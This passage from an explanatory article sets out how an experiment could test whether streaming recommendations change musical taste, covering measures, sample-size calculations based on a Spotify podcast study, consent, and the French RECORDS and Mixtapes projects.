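Participants would rate unfamiliar recordings without names or labels before the experiment, after six months and at the end of the washout. Each time, they would then choose between an unfamiliar jazz album and an unfamiliar rock album and receive the one they chose. The service would also count organic plays of songs it had never recommended to them.

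If the jazz group searched for more jazz than the folk group but didn't rate it higher or choose it more often, the likely explanation would be knowledge or habit. If the jazz group still rated new jazz recordings higher and chose them more often after the washout, that would be strong evidence of a change in taste. Higher ratings alone would be harder to interpret, because people may enjoy a style more and still prefer something else when they have to pick.

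#### How many listeners it would need

Small lasting effects on plays need very large groups. A common rule for comparing two equal groups is

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. It gives roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

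The podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues provides real values. Users shown popular podcasts averaged 0.077 streams, with a standard deviation of about 0.508. A lasting effect of 5 percent of that average, about a sixth of the increase during the experiment, would be 0.00385 streams. The required number is

$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.508^2}{0.00385^2} \approx 279{,}000$$

in each group. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many.

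This assumes that the service assigns people individually. Spotify assigned users in buckets, which made its estimates less precise. Holtz and colleagues report a margin of error of 3.81 percentage points for the increase in streams. Individual assignment would have given a margin of roughly 2.8 to 3.2 points, depending on how they calculated it. To match that precision, an experiment with similar buckets would need about 1.4 to 1.9 times as many people, or roughly 390,000 to 520,000 in each group.

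A study of music might need fewer people, because most users have a listening history that helps predict what they will play. If past and later plays of a genre had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for past plays would reduce the number of people needed from 279,000 to about 142,000. The podcast users had no podcast history on Spotify to adjust for.

Measuring the choice between albums would take far fewer people than measuring the number of plays. If 30 percent of the folk group and 32 percent of the jazz group chose jazz, detecting the difference would take about 8,400 people in each group ($16 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 \div 0.02^2$). Allowing for a 30 percent dropout rate, the study would need to recruit 60,000 people across the five groups. The choice is also a more direct measure of preference, so it is a better main outcome than the number of plays.

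#### Consent

The experiment would deliberately try to change people's taste, so the service should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a group. It could tell people that the study may change the music they hear for several months, without naming the genre, and explain the details afterwards. Asking before assignment also makes it less likely that one group will contain more willing volunteers than another. Participants should be able to leave at any time and have their old recommendations restored. The study should exclude songs under paid promotion, and outside researchers should be free to publish the results, because a company that learned how to shift taste could use the method to increase listening.

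### Linking what people say to what they play

Researchers in France have already built part of what such an experiment would need. The RECORDS project, which began in 2019, asked Deezer users about their tastes and, with their consent, linked their answers to several years of listening. The project also planned interviews in which people would look at and comment on their own listening history, according to *User practices on music streaming platforms*, a summary from France's national research agency (ANR). One aim was to compare how varied people said their taste was with how varied their listening was.

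In 2025 Deezer, the French research centre CNRS and three other institutions announced a successor called Mixtapes, with up to €363,000 in public funding over 54 months. Deezer's *Music streaming* says Mixtapes will study how tastes change over the long term, where people's stated preferences differ from their listening, and how algorithms affect listening. The project's methods can reach tens of thousands of users in France, about as many as the album choice would require.

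Following the same people for years could show whether they say they like jazz before or after they start listening to it. If the liking usually comes first, recommendations of jazz are less likely to have created it. But the announced plans rely on surveys, interviews and listening records, and do not randomly assign recommendations, so they cannot show how many people would have come to like jazz without the recommendations.
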